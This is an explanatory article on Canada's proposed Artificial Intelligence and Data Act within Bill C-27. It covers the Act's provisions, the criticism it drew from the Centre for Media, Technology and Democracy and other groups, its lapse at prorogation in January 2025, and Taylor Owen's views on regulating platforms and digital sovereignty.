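# Taylor Owen on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27)

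## What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act proposed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first attempt at a general law on artificial intelligence. The federal government introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. AIDA would have regulated businesses that build, supply or run AI systems. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, which the bill left for later regulations to define. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, drafted AIDA and would have administered it.

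Taylor Owen holds the Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications at McGill University in Montreal and is the founding director of its Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. He hosts *Machines Like Us*, a Globe and Mail podcast about technology. In 2022 the federal government appointed him to its expert advisory group on online safety legislation, and in 2025 it named him to its AI Strategy Task Force. His view of AIDA carries weight in Canadian digital policy largely because he studies platform and AI regulation and ministers have asked for his advice on both. However, the detailed written criticism of the bill came from the Centre under other people's names, so his own opinions need to be described separately.

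### Whom the Act bound

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have enacted three statutes, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). The first, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the private-sector privacy rules that Canada adopted in 2000. The second would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose privacy penalties. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which had 41 sections.

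AIDA's regulatory duties applied only to private-sector activity in the course of international or interprovincial trade. A person, including a company or partnership, was "responsible" for an AI system if they designed it, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation, so several firms could be responsible for the same system. The wider category of "regulated activity" also included processing data about human activities in order to design, develop or use an AI system.

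The Act excluded federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency). Cabinet could exclude other federal or provincial bodies. ISED later explained its interpretation of the Act's scope in the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which came out on 13 March 2023 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). Under that interpretation, a university researcher who published a model had no duties, because a model alone is not a complete AI system. Duties applied to a firm that trained the model on its own data and put a working high-impact system on the market, and to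 a second firm that ran the system commercially.

### The definitions

Slides by Thomasen (2023), a law professor at the University of British Columbia, reproduce the bill's definition of an AI system as a technological system that worked at least partly autonomously on "data related to human activities" and that generated content or made decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition listed genetic algorithms (search methods modelled on natural selection), neural networks and machine learning, but it also included the words "or another technique", so it excluded very few systems because of their method. The condition that the data relate to human activities was narrower and, on its face, would exclude a program that forecast the weather from satellite readings.

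The bill defined "harm" as bodily or mental injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. It used "serious harm" and "material harm" without defining either.

The bill defined "biased output" separately, as output that "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification" on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex, or on a combination of grounds. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to prevent or reduce a group's disadvantage. In its companion document, the government tried to explain "justification" using the example of credit. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan, so a lender's system could properly use it. The system would be biased if it amplified that correlation or used proxies for race or gender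 as indicators of creditworthiness.

The proposed Act defined a high-impact system only as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". In a House speech on 7 March 2023, republished by the website openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament read out this definition and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant.

### The duties, in order

Sections 6 to 12 set out the duties. Anyone who handled anonymized data in a regulated activity had to establish measures for anonymizing it and for using or managing it. Anyone responsible for an AI system had to assess whether it was high-impact (section 7).

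The person responsible for a high-impact system would have had to establish measures to "identify, assess and mitigate" the risks of harm or biased output from its use (section 8), and measures to monitor whether people complied with the first set and whether it worked (section 9). The original clauses required each of these duties to be carried out "in accordance with the regulations"; *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) prints them alongside later changes.

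Section 10 required a firm to keep records describing its measures "in general terms" and giving the reasons for its assessment under section 7 of whether a system was high-impact. A firm that decided its system was not high-impact still had to record why.

The Act proposed two disclosure duties for high-impact systems. Anyone who made such a system available or managed its operation would have to publish a plain-language description of it on a public website (section 11). The description would cover the system's use or intended use, the content it generated or the decisions, recommendations or predictions it made, and the mitigation measures. The person responsible for the system would also have to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if its use resulted, or was likely to result, in material harm (section 12).

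### Orders and penalties

The minister could order a firm to hand over its records. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a firm had broken any of sections 6 to 12, or had ignored an order for records, the minister could require it to carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense. The minister could then order the firm to act on the findings. The minister could stop only high-impact systems, and only with reasonable grounds to believe that use of the system gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could also order firms to publish information about their compliance, though not confidential business information. Once the minister filed an order in the Federal Court, it became enforceable as an order of that court.

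Charland and colleagues give the maximum penalties in Canadian dollars. Prosecutors would have proceeded by indictment in the more serious cases and by summary conviction, a simpler procedure, in the rest.

| Offence | Organization, on indictment | Organization, on summary conviction | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sections 6 to 12; obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater | $5 million or 2%, whichever is greater | Fine at the court's discretion on indictment; up to $50,000 on summary conviction |
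| General offences (sections 38 and 39) | $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater | $20 million or 4%, whichever is greater | On indictment, a fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both; on summary conviction, up to $100,000, two years less a day, or both |

The maximum penalty for breaching a regulatory duty would have been $30 million for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and $10 million for any company with revenue below about $333 million. An accused firm could have defended itself by showing due diligence.

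The bill's general offences were crimes in the ordinary sense and applied whether or not a system was high-impact. The first was possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from an offence. The second was making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm to a person or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about that risk, if the system then caused such harm or damage. The third was making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if that loss followed.

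AIDA also allowed for administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial, but it contained no amounts for them.

### What the text left to regulation

Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, went through the bill clause by clause to establish who would fill the gaps. Most of the work fell to the Governor in Council, which in practice means the federal cabinet. Cabinet would have made the rules on:

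- the criteria for a high-impact system, and how to assess a system against them;
- the measures for anonymizing data, mitigating risk and monitoring;
- what counts as material harm;
- the qualifications of auditors;
- almost the whole scheme of administrative penalties, including which breaches attract one, how serious each breach is, the amounts, and any right of appeal.

The minister alone would have made the regulations on record-keeping, on when and how firms publish their descriptions, and on the form of the notice of material harm. Sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 would not have applied to any system until cabinet had set the criteria for high-impact systems. The companion document planned six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the draft and three more before the first regulations took effect. AIDA would therefore have applied no sooner than 2025, two years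 after Royal Assent, the final step in making a bill law.

The same minister would enforce the act. This would be the Minister of Industry unless cabinet designated another minister. The minister could name a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate any power to that official except the power to make regulations. The minister could also appoint analysts and an advisory committee. Scassa notes that the commissioner's role in the bill was "to assist the Minister", whereas other federal commissioners have their own agencies and statutory powers. The government said it chose this model because early enforcement decisions would shape policy, so the two functions needed to work closely together. It planned to spend the first years on education and voluntary compliance. The minister could refer cases for prosecution, but the Public Prosecution Service of Canada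 would decide whether to proceed.

### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer with stores in several provinces licenses a machine-learning tool that scores résumés and recommends whom to interview, and that both the retailer and the vendor, which sells the tool across Canada, meet the bill's condition about interprovincial trade. The tool is an AI system under the bill because it processes data about people's working lives and makes recommendations. Both companies are responsible for it, the vendor because it designed the tool and made it available, and the retailer because it manages the tool's operation.

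Both must therefore assess whether the tool is high-impact, and neither has any criteria to apply. The companion document strongly suggested that it would be, since systems that screen people for jobs or services were among those it listed as "of interest" to the government, along with biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale, and systems critical to health and safety. But the list had no legal force. In November 2023, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent a House committee the full text of amendments that would have put the classes of use into the Act itself. If cabinet included hiring tools, the retailer's position would be as follows.

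| Duty | Fixed by the statute | Unknown until regulations exist |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The retailer must decide whether the tool is high-impact and record its reasons | The criteria and the method |
| Mitigate | Measures must address harm and biased output, including indirect discrimination | Which measures are enough |
| Monitor | The retailer must check that staff follow the measures and that they work | How, and how often |
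| Keep records | A general description of the measures | Form, detail and any additional records |
| Publish | A web page on how the retailer uses the tool, what it recommends and the safeguards | Timing, manner and any additional content |
| Notify | The minister must hear of actual or likely material harm as soon as feasible | What harm is "material", and the form of notice |

Suppose the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment and so ranks women lower than men with similar skills. Under the bill, this is indirect adverse differentiation by sex, and it counts as biased output unless the retailer can justify it. The bill does not specify how the retailer should have tested for this pattern or how large a difference in scores requires correction. A woman who misses out on a job this way may well have suffered economic loss, which is harm under the bill. The retailer would know its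 exact maximum fine, but whether her loss is material, or would be only if the tool had rejected a thousand women, depends on a regulation that nobody had written.

### From first reading to committee

The government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. Scassa reports that the Act surprised many, and that the minister's mandate letter of December 2021 mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination and support for research. The privacy parts of C-27, by contrast, followed years of committee studies and requests for reform from the Privacy Commissioner. They largely repeated Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. The government added AIDA to these privacy measures and promised to consult broadly on the regulations after the bill had passed.

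Several members objected to the combination during second reading, when the House debates a bill's principle. In the debate of 20 April 2023, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the Conservative Cheryl Gallant wanted a stand-alone AI bill, and Lindsay Mathyssen of the New Democratic Party (NDP) suggested that splitting C-27 in two might give members more time. But her NDP colleague Brian Masse argued that if the House refused to send the bill to committee, it would go back to the government and hundreds of witnesses would lose the chance to discuss it in public.

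The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of the bill's progress, lists six days of second-reading debate between 4 November 2022 and 24 April 2023. On the last day, the House voted twice, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent all three statutes together to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU).

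## The Centre's objections, 2022 to 2023

The Centre published its criticism of AIDA in two documents, both written with other institutions. The first appeared less than five months after the government introduced the bill, and the second while INDU was studying it.

The first, *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), came out on 2 November 2022. It covered Bill C-27 as a whole but focused mainly on AIDA. Its six authors were Christelle Tessono, Yuan Stevens, Momin Malik, Sonja Solomun, Supriya Dwivedi and Sam Andrey, who worked across the Centre, the Cybersecure Policy Exchange at Toronto Metropolitan University, and Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

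In October 2023 the Centre and the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University that had absorbed the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, held a one-day roundtable. More than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry discussed the earlier report's proposals. In November the two organizations addressed their *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) to INDU. They took sole responsibility for its recommendations.

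The criticisms from 2022 and 2023 are documented as the Centre's rather than Taylor Owen's. He is not a named author of the 2022 report. The submission names the 29 roundtable participants who agreed to be listed, including five other people from the Centre but not Owen. A few participants stayed anonymous, so he may still have attended. His earliest comment bearing on the bill appears to be in a video from 5 March 2024, quoted in McGill University's *AI and Canada's proposed Online Harms Act* (2024), in which he suggested that Canada might regulate older technologies first.

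### An undefined "high-impact" system

Cabinet had not yet defined "high-impact", and Tessono and colleagues objected that companies would have to report material harm only from systems they had themselves classified as high-impact. A year later, the Dais and the Centre added that AIDA ranked AI systems by impact, because it applied only to high-impact ones, but neither defined that category nor gave any factors for deciding which systems belonged in it.

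In the 2022 report, Tessono and colleagues also criticized the definition of AI. The CPPA covered "automated decision systems" that assist or replace human judgment, while AIDA covered systems that process data about human activities. A system making a kind of decision that no human had ever made could fall outside the CPPA, and one that processed data about machines could fall outside AIDA, so a person might have recourse under only one of the two laws. They wanted a single definition based on what systems produce, such as predictions and recommendations. They also worried that if a law defined AI by a list of techniques, a firm could avoid it by calling its product statistics. This was less of a risk under AIDA because its list was open-ended.

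ISED defended the use of regulations in its companion document of March 2023, arguing that they would allow the government to identify systems precisely, stay compatible with the European Union's AI Act and update the rules as the technology changed. It also listed factors that the government would weigh, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and how well other laws already covered the risk, but the document did not bind a future cabinet. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called it an "information and marketing document" that left the fundamental criticisms unanswered.

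Hadfield, Arai and Gazendam of the University of Toronto gave a more developed defence in *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward*, written after the second-reading vote of April 2023. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, then directed the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. They called the decision to leave specifics to regulation "a sound strategy". They argued that a law on AI will need frequent revision, and that expert agencies can write and revise regulations faster than Parliament can amend a statute. But they thought the government's plan to spend two years on the first regulations would largely undo this advantage, so they proposed early "safe harbours" for the interim. For example, a lender could use an algorithm to assess loan applications without fear of liability if a certified auditor had found the system fair.

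This is a good argument for keeping technical detail out of the Act, but a weaker one for leaving out the category itself, because Parliament can set a starting list and still let cabinet change it. The Dais and the Centre proposed that the Act set out the factors, deem a minimum set of systems to be high-impact, and allow additions by regulation.

By then the government had moved most of the way. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister, told INDU on 26 September 2023 that he would propose amendments, and he sent an overview on 3 October, according to Mondaq's *Legislative update*. The law firm Gowling WLG noted that his proposals would let regulations amend the list of high-impact systems and would remove the duty on firms to assess their own systems under section 7. The full text, which the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry sent on 28 November, set out seven classes of use:

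- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide services to a person, at what cost and in what order;
- biometric identification without consent, and the assessment of a person's behaviour or state of mind from biometric data;
- the moderation and ranking of content on social media and search engines;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that another law already covers;
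- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
- police work.

In response to the October overview, the Dais and the Centre welcomed the new definition of AI and its closer fit with the European approach. They called it "a step in the right direction" to deem systems in scope instead of leaving businesses to evaluate themselves. However, roundtable participants feared that such a specific list of systems was an over-correction and might miss areas such as financial services and immigration. The November text partly addresses financial services, since a loan is ordinarily understood as a service that a bank decides whether to provide. Immigration is less clear, because an applicant before a tribunal would be a party to proceedings, but someone whose visa form is sorted by a program might not be.

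Even after the amendments, the Dais and the Centre also wanted a ban on systems used to read a person's state of mind from the face or body. They noted in their submission that researchers have debunked this practice, and that a high-impact label would permit such systems subject to safeguards.

### A minister who promotes AI and polices it

ISED funds AI companies and encourages businesses to adopt AI. Under AIDA, its minister would also have policed them, through a commissioner whose powers all came from the minister. Tessono and colleagues concluded that such a commissioner would find it difficult to be critical. They did not consider the bill's advisory committee a substitute, because it had no staff, budget or enforcement powers and would apparently meet only when the minister wished.

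They compared this with the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the United States Congress that would have created a technology bureau with at least 50 new staff inside the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, and added 25 people to the commission's enforcement division. They suggested three possible enforcers for Canada: the Privacy Commissioner, with stronger powers than an ombudsperson's; a new tribunal for AIDA; or the privacy tribunal that Bill C-27 already proposed, with AI added to its work.

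By 2023 the question had narrowed to who should appoint the commissioner. The Dais and the Centre compared three procedures in federal law.

| Appointment | Who decides | Existing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | The House of Commons, the Senate or both approve the candidate after consultation with all party leaders | Auditor General, Privacy Commissioner |
| Governor in Council | Cabinet approves the minister's recommendation after an open selection process, and the Governor General makes the formal appointment | Competition Commissioner, chair of the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator |
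| Ministerial | The responsible minister approves the candidate | Director responsible for the Investment Canada Act |

AIDA used the third. The submission favoured the first, because a parliamentary appointee answers to Parliament and not to the government, but treated the second as acceptable. Under either, the government could still make policy through legislation and regulations while someone else enforced them. Some roundtable participants wanted a new body, while others wanted to give the work to the Privacy Commissioner, who already had the expertise and infrastructure. Participants also doubted that one person could do the job without a well-staffed office and the cooperation of other regulators.

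The government still held that policy and enforcement belonged together. Hemmadi (2023), in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, reported that a senior official also argued that not all regulators are agents of Parliament, citing the commissioners of competition and patents. The official is right, and the point counts against the claim that only a parliamentary appointment would be adequate, but it does not justify the arrangement in the bill. Cabinet appoints the Competition Commissioner, who, according to Tessono and colleagues, does not report directly to the minister, and the submission listed that office as an example of its second choice.

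The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry acknowledged the complaint about a conflict of interest and proposed amendments in November 2023 that would have transferred the powers of investigation from the minister to the commissioner. The commissioner could have entered premises, copied data and tested AI systems, and would have published an annual report. The office would have stayed inside ISED, though, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a problem. The commissioner could therefore have completed an investigation without the minister, but would have needed the minister's agreement for the result to bind the company.

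### No public consultation before the bill

Tessono and colleagues knew of only one consultation on AIDA before its introduction, with the government's own advisory council on AI, and could find no public record of what the council had said. They contrasted this with ISED's recent consultations on quantum technology and bankruptcy rules, which showed that the department was able to consult. They asked ISED to consult formally with researchers, lawyers, community advocates and groups that AI systems were likely to disadvantage. They also asked it to release its Gender-based Analysis Plus of the bill, a federal assessment of how a policy affects different groups of people.

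The objection was partly about substance. As a framework law, AIDA would have moved decisions from Parliament to later regulations, and the minister would have decided whether and how to consult on them. People who had no say in the bill were therefore not guaranteed one in the regulations. Tessono and colleagues saw a particular risk for marginalized communities, whose experience of discrimination was the reason for having rules on biased output.

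ISED promised to consult on the regulations. Champagne told INDU in September 2023 that officials had held more than 300 meetings with business leaders, academics and civil society since the bill's introduction, as Hemmadi reported. The minister attributed his amendments to those meetings, but the meetings took place after the government had settled the structure of the Act. Teresa Scassa, who sat on the federal AI advisory council, told Hemmadi that the amendments and later regulations would leave "the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation". The law professor Michael Geist (2023) had objected in April that the bill "never received a full public consultation", and wanted the government to start over.

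The Dais and the Centre cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of a more transparent process. They also cited an open letter in which 45 organizations and experts had asked Champagne to separate AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27. They themselves asked INDU for more public engagement before AIDA became law.

### Groups, public bodies, bans and audits

AIDA's definition of harm covered only individuals. The Dais and the Centre argued that some harms show up only across a population, as when a system profiles one racial group, and that others, such as interference in an election, have no single victim. They pointed out that the government's own Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy for federal departments, already referred to "individuals or communities". The Government of Canada had replied in the companion document that the duty to check for bias would protect groups,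 and that harm to many individuals would count as more severe. The duty to check for bias covers discrimination but not disinformation or damage to the environment. Under the November amendments, cabinet would have had to consider social harms before changing the list of high-impact systems, but a firm's duty to reduce risk would still have covered only "harm or biased output".

The Centre's position on public bodies shifted. In 2022 Tessono and colleagues wanted AIDA to cover federal institutions because they saw no legal or constitutional reason to exempt them. They cited the federal police force's unlawful use of the Clearview AI face recognition service. In its 2023 submission, the Centre accepted that AIDA was a private-sector law and called for separate legislation on government use, partly because a commissioner inside ISED was badly placed to oversee other departments. The Minister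 of Innovation, Science and Industry answered that the Charter of Rights and the Directive already bound the government, and that AIDA would apply to companies that sold high-impact systems to police forces and courts. The vendor of a face recognition tool would therefore have had duties under the Act, but the police force using it would not. In the submission, the Centre called this a double standard and noted that the Directive is not legally enforceable and does not cover internal uses such as hiring.

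Both documents asked for bans on some uses of AI, including systems that exploit children or people with disabilities and "social scoring", in which public authorities rate people's behaviour and treat them worse for a low score. Tessono and colleagues also wanted to ban automated face recognition in public places, with very limited exceptions. AIDA's criminal offences applied only to cases involving stolen data, intent or serious harm, so they would not have kept such systems off the market. The submission also asked for minimum transparency rules for lower-impact AI systems, without heavy paperwork for small firms. The November amendments included one such rule, which would have required any AI system that a person could mistake for a human to identify itself.

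The bill also gave the public no way to complain. The minister needed "reasonable grounds" to order an audit, and the bill did not specify where those grounds would come from. The Dais and the Centre wanted individuals and groups to be able to complain to an independent commissioner, who could also audit companies before anything had gone wrong. Roundtable participants also asked for stronger whistleblower protection. The amended text would have allowed an audit when a breach was likely or had already occurred, but it still required reasonable grounds.

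The audits were also a problem, because a company under suspicion could conduct its own or choose and pay the auditor. Tessono and colleagues cited a two-year study of environmental audits, which found that auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they were inspecting. They added that AI auditing had no professional code and that nobody had settled which discipline should oversee it. The amendments answered the objection about audits better than the other lesser points, because they would have let the commissioner conduct audits directly.

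### Amending the bill or withdrawing it

The Centre criticized AIDA heavily but still suggested how to repair it. The submission presented its five areas of concern as changes to make "if the AIDA moves forward". Andrey used almost the same condition when he presented the joint recommendations to INDU on 2 November 2023 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 094*, 2023). He chose three of them (group harms, an independent commissioner and rules for the public sector) and conceded that the last "would not be an easy amendment job".

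Other witnesses that day went further. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology to take the "undercooked" AI part out of Bill C-27 and send it for a full public consultation. He feared Canada would become a dumping ground for AI practices that larger jurisdictions did not allow. If the committee could not remove AIDA, he wanted a commissioner who reported to Parliament and a review of the Act within two years. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition concerned with national security laws, asked for AIDA to be withdrawn.

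Bianca Wylie, a specialist in public-interest technology, urged INDU at another hearing to strike AIDA from the bill. She rejected the idea that "something is better than nothing". In her view, the government had never given a coherent reason for the law, and a single statute could not sensibly govern uses of AI as different as medicine, bus routes and day care. Better definitions or a more independent commissioner would not meet that objection. Both Wylie and Hatfield had attended the October roundtable, but being listed as a participant did not imply agreement with the submission.

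The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry argued for continuing with the bill, warning that without AIDA, AI systems would stay unregulated in Canada "for many more years". Hadfield and colleagues argued that holding off on legislation could never give businesses the certainty they wanted. According to Hemmadi, some civil society groups thought it made sense to improve the bill because many members of Parliament seemed willing to keep advancing it. Calls to restart continued into 2024. Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law is like a race car without an engine* (2024) reported that Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and another roundtable participant, told INDU at the end of January that the government should begin again with a proper public consultation.

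## Owen's case for starting with platforms, and the bill's death, 2024 to 2025

While INDU's witnesses argued over whether to amend AIDA or start again, Taylor Owen suggested that a general AI law might be the wrong place to begin. He made the suggestion on 5 March 2024 in a short commentary for GZERO AI, a weekly video series, about a week after the government introduced Bill C-63, which contained the Online Harms Act. According to GZERO Media's transcript, he said governments were struggling to regulate "something as opaque and unknown as the existential risk of AI" and might do better to start with harms they already knew about. "Instead of broad sweeping legislation for AI", they could begin with older technologies such as social media platforms, which he said help to spread many of the harms AI creates.

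Owen did not mention AIDA, a sweeping AI bill then in committee, and the contrast he drew fits it badly. AIDA's duties concerned injury, economic loss and discrimination, which are familiar harms, and it made no separate provision for existential risk. His argument works better as a claim about where to intervene, because the company that distributes harmful content is often easier for a regulator to reach than the person who made it.

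His example was sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images or videos made with AI. He called them deeply problematic in themselves but worried most about their spread, so he argued that Canada needed to regulate the social media that distributes them rather than their creation. According to Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues (2024), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-63*, the existing crime of sharing intimate images without consent may not cover deepfakes of adults. The Online Harms Act expressly included them.

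### How the Online Harms Act would have worked

Owen described the Act as making social media companies responsible for reducing the dangers their products create, without expecting them to remove every harmful post. He was concerned about how their algorithms might amplify harmful posts or help to target them.

Benmoussa and colleagues list seven types of harmful content in the bill: content that sexually victimizes a child or revictimizes a survivor, intimate content shared without consent, content used to bully a child, content that induces a child to self-harm, and content that foments hatred, incites violence, or incites violent extremism or terrorism. The Act would have applied to social media services above a size set by regulation, and to smaller ones that cabinet considered a significant risk. It excluded search engines and private messages.

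The operator of a regulated service would have had to:

1. assess the risk that its users would be exposed to harmful content;
2. take measures to reduce that risk;
3. let users flag harmful content and block other users, and tell both the person who flagged a post and the person who posted it what action it had taken;
4. publish a digital safety plan containing the risk assessment, the measures and evidence of their effectiveness, the resources behind them, and the volume of harmful content on the service;
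5. give data to accredited research or advocacy organizations when the regulator ordered it.

The regulator, a new Digital Safety Commission, would have judged whether the measures were adequate by considering how well they worked, how many users the service had and what the company could afford. Operators would have had no general duty to search for harmful content.

The bill set a stricter rule for two of the seven types, child sexual abuse content and non-consensual intimate content. Owen mentioned only the intimate images. An operator would have had to block either type within 24 hours of a flag, unless it found the flag frivolous or made in bad faith. The user who posted the content or the user who flagged it could then have asked the operator to review its decision, and anyone in Canada could have complained to the Commission about either type.

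Cabinet would have appointed the Commission's three to five members, the method the Centre had accepted as second best for AIDA's commissioner. The Commission could have ordered a company to comply and imposed an administrative penalty of up to 6% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater. But like AIDA, the Online Harms Act left important matters to regulation, including the size threshold and the design features that would protect children.

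### The end of Bill C-27

INDU finished hearing witnesses on Bill C-27 in February 2024. On 8 April it began clause-by-clause review, in which members vote on a bill's wording. The review stopped at the end of May, and Parliament of Canada's *C-27* lists only three more meetings on the bill, all in September.

At the last of these, on 26 September, the committee was still on clause 2, which contained the new privacy act. *Evidence Number 136* (2024), from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, shows that little of the morning went to the bill. Members first debated a motion about a federal clean-technology fund. They then returned to a Conservative amendment that would have given the proposed privacy tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner. Brian Masse of the NDP suggested waiting for the government to come back with a revised position, and the Conservative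 Rick Perkins took the opportunity to propose a study of subsidies for electric vehicles. The chair thanked him for "the short intermission on Bill C-27" and soon let the department's officials leave.

Two weeks earlier, Yoshua Bengio, the Université de Montréal AI researcher, had predicted that AIDA "is probably not going to go through" (Hemmadi, 2024, *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is 'unfortunate'*). In November, INDU confirmed that it would not resume before February 2025. According to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), the committee had by then held 31 meetings, heard 69 witnesses and considered 11 amendments, with many more still waiting. In a House debate on 10 December, the NDP proposed splitting the privacy and AI parts of the bill so that each could move faster, according to openparliament.ca's summary (2024).

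On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament, ending its session. According to the law firm Fasken (2025), prorogation terminated all bills that had not received Royal Assent. These included Bill C-27, the Online Harms Act and a cybersecurity bill, C-26. INDU had not reached AIDA's own clauses by then.

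### Explanations of the failure

Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's death. It also ended two other digital bills, so problems specific to AIDA can't fully explain the outcome. But AIDA was introduced in June 2022, and the delay that left it still in committee two and a half years later needs explaining.

In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, McGill geographers Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) blame the Act itself. They describe "a series of missed opportunities that so delayed the Act that it died", and trace the trouble to the Act's origin in ISED, a department whose purpose was economic development. Only nine of ISED's 300-odd invitation-only meetings on the bill were with civil society. AIDA also did nothing for workers, including people abroad who clean the data companies use to train AI systems. Brandusescu and Sieber wanted other departments to lead a redraft, with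 the public involved from the start.

The part of this account about consultation is well supported. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology in the 45th Parliament*, Teresa Scassa told INDU in the next Parliament that the lack of consultation had bred misconceptions and made it very difficult to move the bill forward. The government did not explain its approach until it released the companion document, nine months after introducing the bill. Generative AI had reached the public by then, in November 2022, and the bill "was not prepared" for it. The part about workers explains less of the delay. Workers' rights are not among the six issues that Mondaq lists as the most frequent in committee, while harms from AI came up in 65% of meetings and the privacy tribunal in 60%.

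Gowling WLG (2025) puts more weight on procedure. Combining privacy and AI in one bill made agreement harder, and the parties reached an impasse over the tribunal, which the opposition thought would slow enforcement and weaken the Privacy Commissioner. This matches the September meetings, where a privacy dispute held up the rest of the bill. But AIDA might not have passed alone, because the parties were divided on it too, so splitting the bill would probably have helped the privacy act more.

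The politicians blamed each other for the bill's slow progress. In a motion partly reproduced by Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, Perkins complained that Champagne had accused the opposition of slowing the bill when the minister himself had delayed it for a year. Slaw also quotes Kris Klein of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, who saw "classic delays" and did not think any one party was to blame.

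The critics also wanted different things. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists narrow scope and the lack of independent enforcement among the common complaints. But Sookman (2024), who called AIDA "deeply flawed", warned against rushing into rules that could put Canada at odds with other leading nations. Widening the Act to satisfy those who found it too narrow would have given critics like Sookman another reason to oppose it.

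### Owen's reading

Owen's first published responses to the collapse looked ahead to the federal election of April 2025. In March he and Peter MacLeod called for a minister of communications with an urgent mandate to protect the country's information system, according to McGill University's *Canada Faces an Information War* (2025). On 7 April he and Helen Hayes, the Centre's associate director for policy, argued in the Globe and Mail that the lack of regulation had left Canada open to American antagonism, foreign interference and unreliable information (*How the next government can protect Canada's information ecosystem*, 2025).

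Owen and Helen A. Hayes proposed a Tech Accountability and Sovereignty Act, a single focused law that would combine key elements of the failed bills on online harms, AI and cybersecurity. McGill University's *Taylor Owen and Helen A. Hayes on Protecting Canada's Digital Sovereignty* (2025) summarizes their case as one of national security, at a time when Canadians saw the United States as a greater foreign threat than China or Russia. A year earlier, Owen had argued for starting with known harms and had not mentioned sovereignty. A dispute over one part of Bill C-27 had just stopped the rest of it, and a law assembled from three failed bills could stall in the same way unless it included very few parts of them.

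In a September 2025 interview on *Uncommons*, the podcast of Liberal member of Parliament Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, Owen discussed what had gone wrong. He said that AIDA had been in tension with the approach to online harms because two departments had worked separately. ISED wrote AIDA, while the Department of Canadian Heritage led the consultations on online harms.

For example, the amendments that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed in November 2023 would have made the systems that moderate and rank social media content high-impact under AIDA. Three months later, the government introduced the Online Harms Act to regulate the risks of the same services. One recommendation algorithm could therefore have come under both a commissioner inside ISED and a separate Digital Safety Commission, each applying its own definition of harm.

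Owen also contrasted AIDA with the long consultation behind the proposed Online Harms Act. In July 2021 the government published a plan that relied on platforms to identify and remove harmful content. Many respondents feared the plan would threaten freedom of expression and privacy. In 2022 a group of 12 experts, including Owen, met for ten weekly workshops and recommended the "duty to act responsibly" that became the centre of the Act. The Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* also records a citizens' assembly, 19 roundtables, and a sharing circle and interviews with Indigenous participants.

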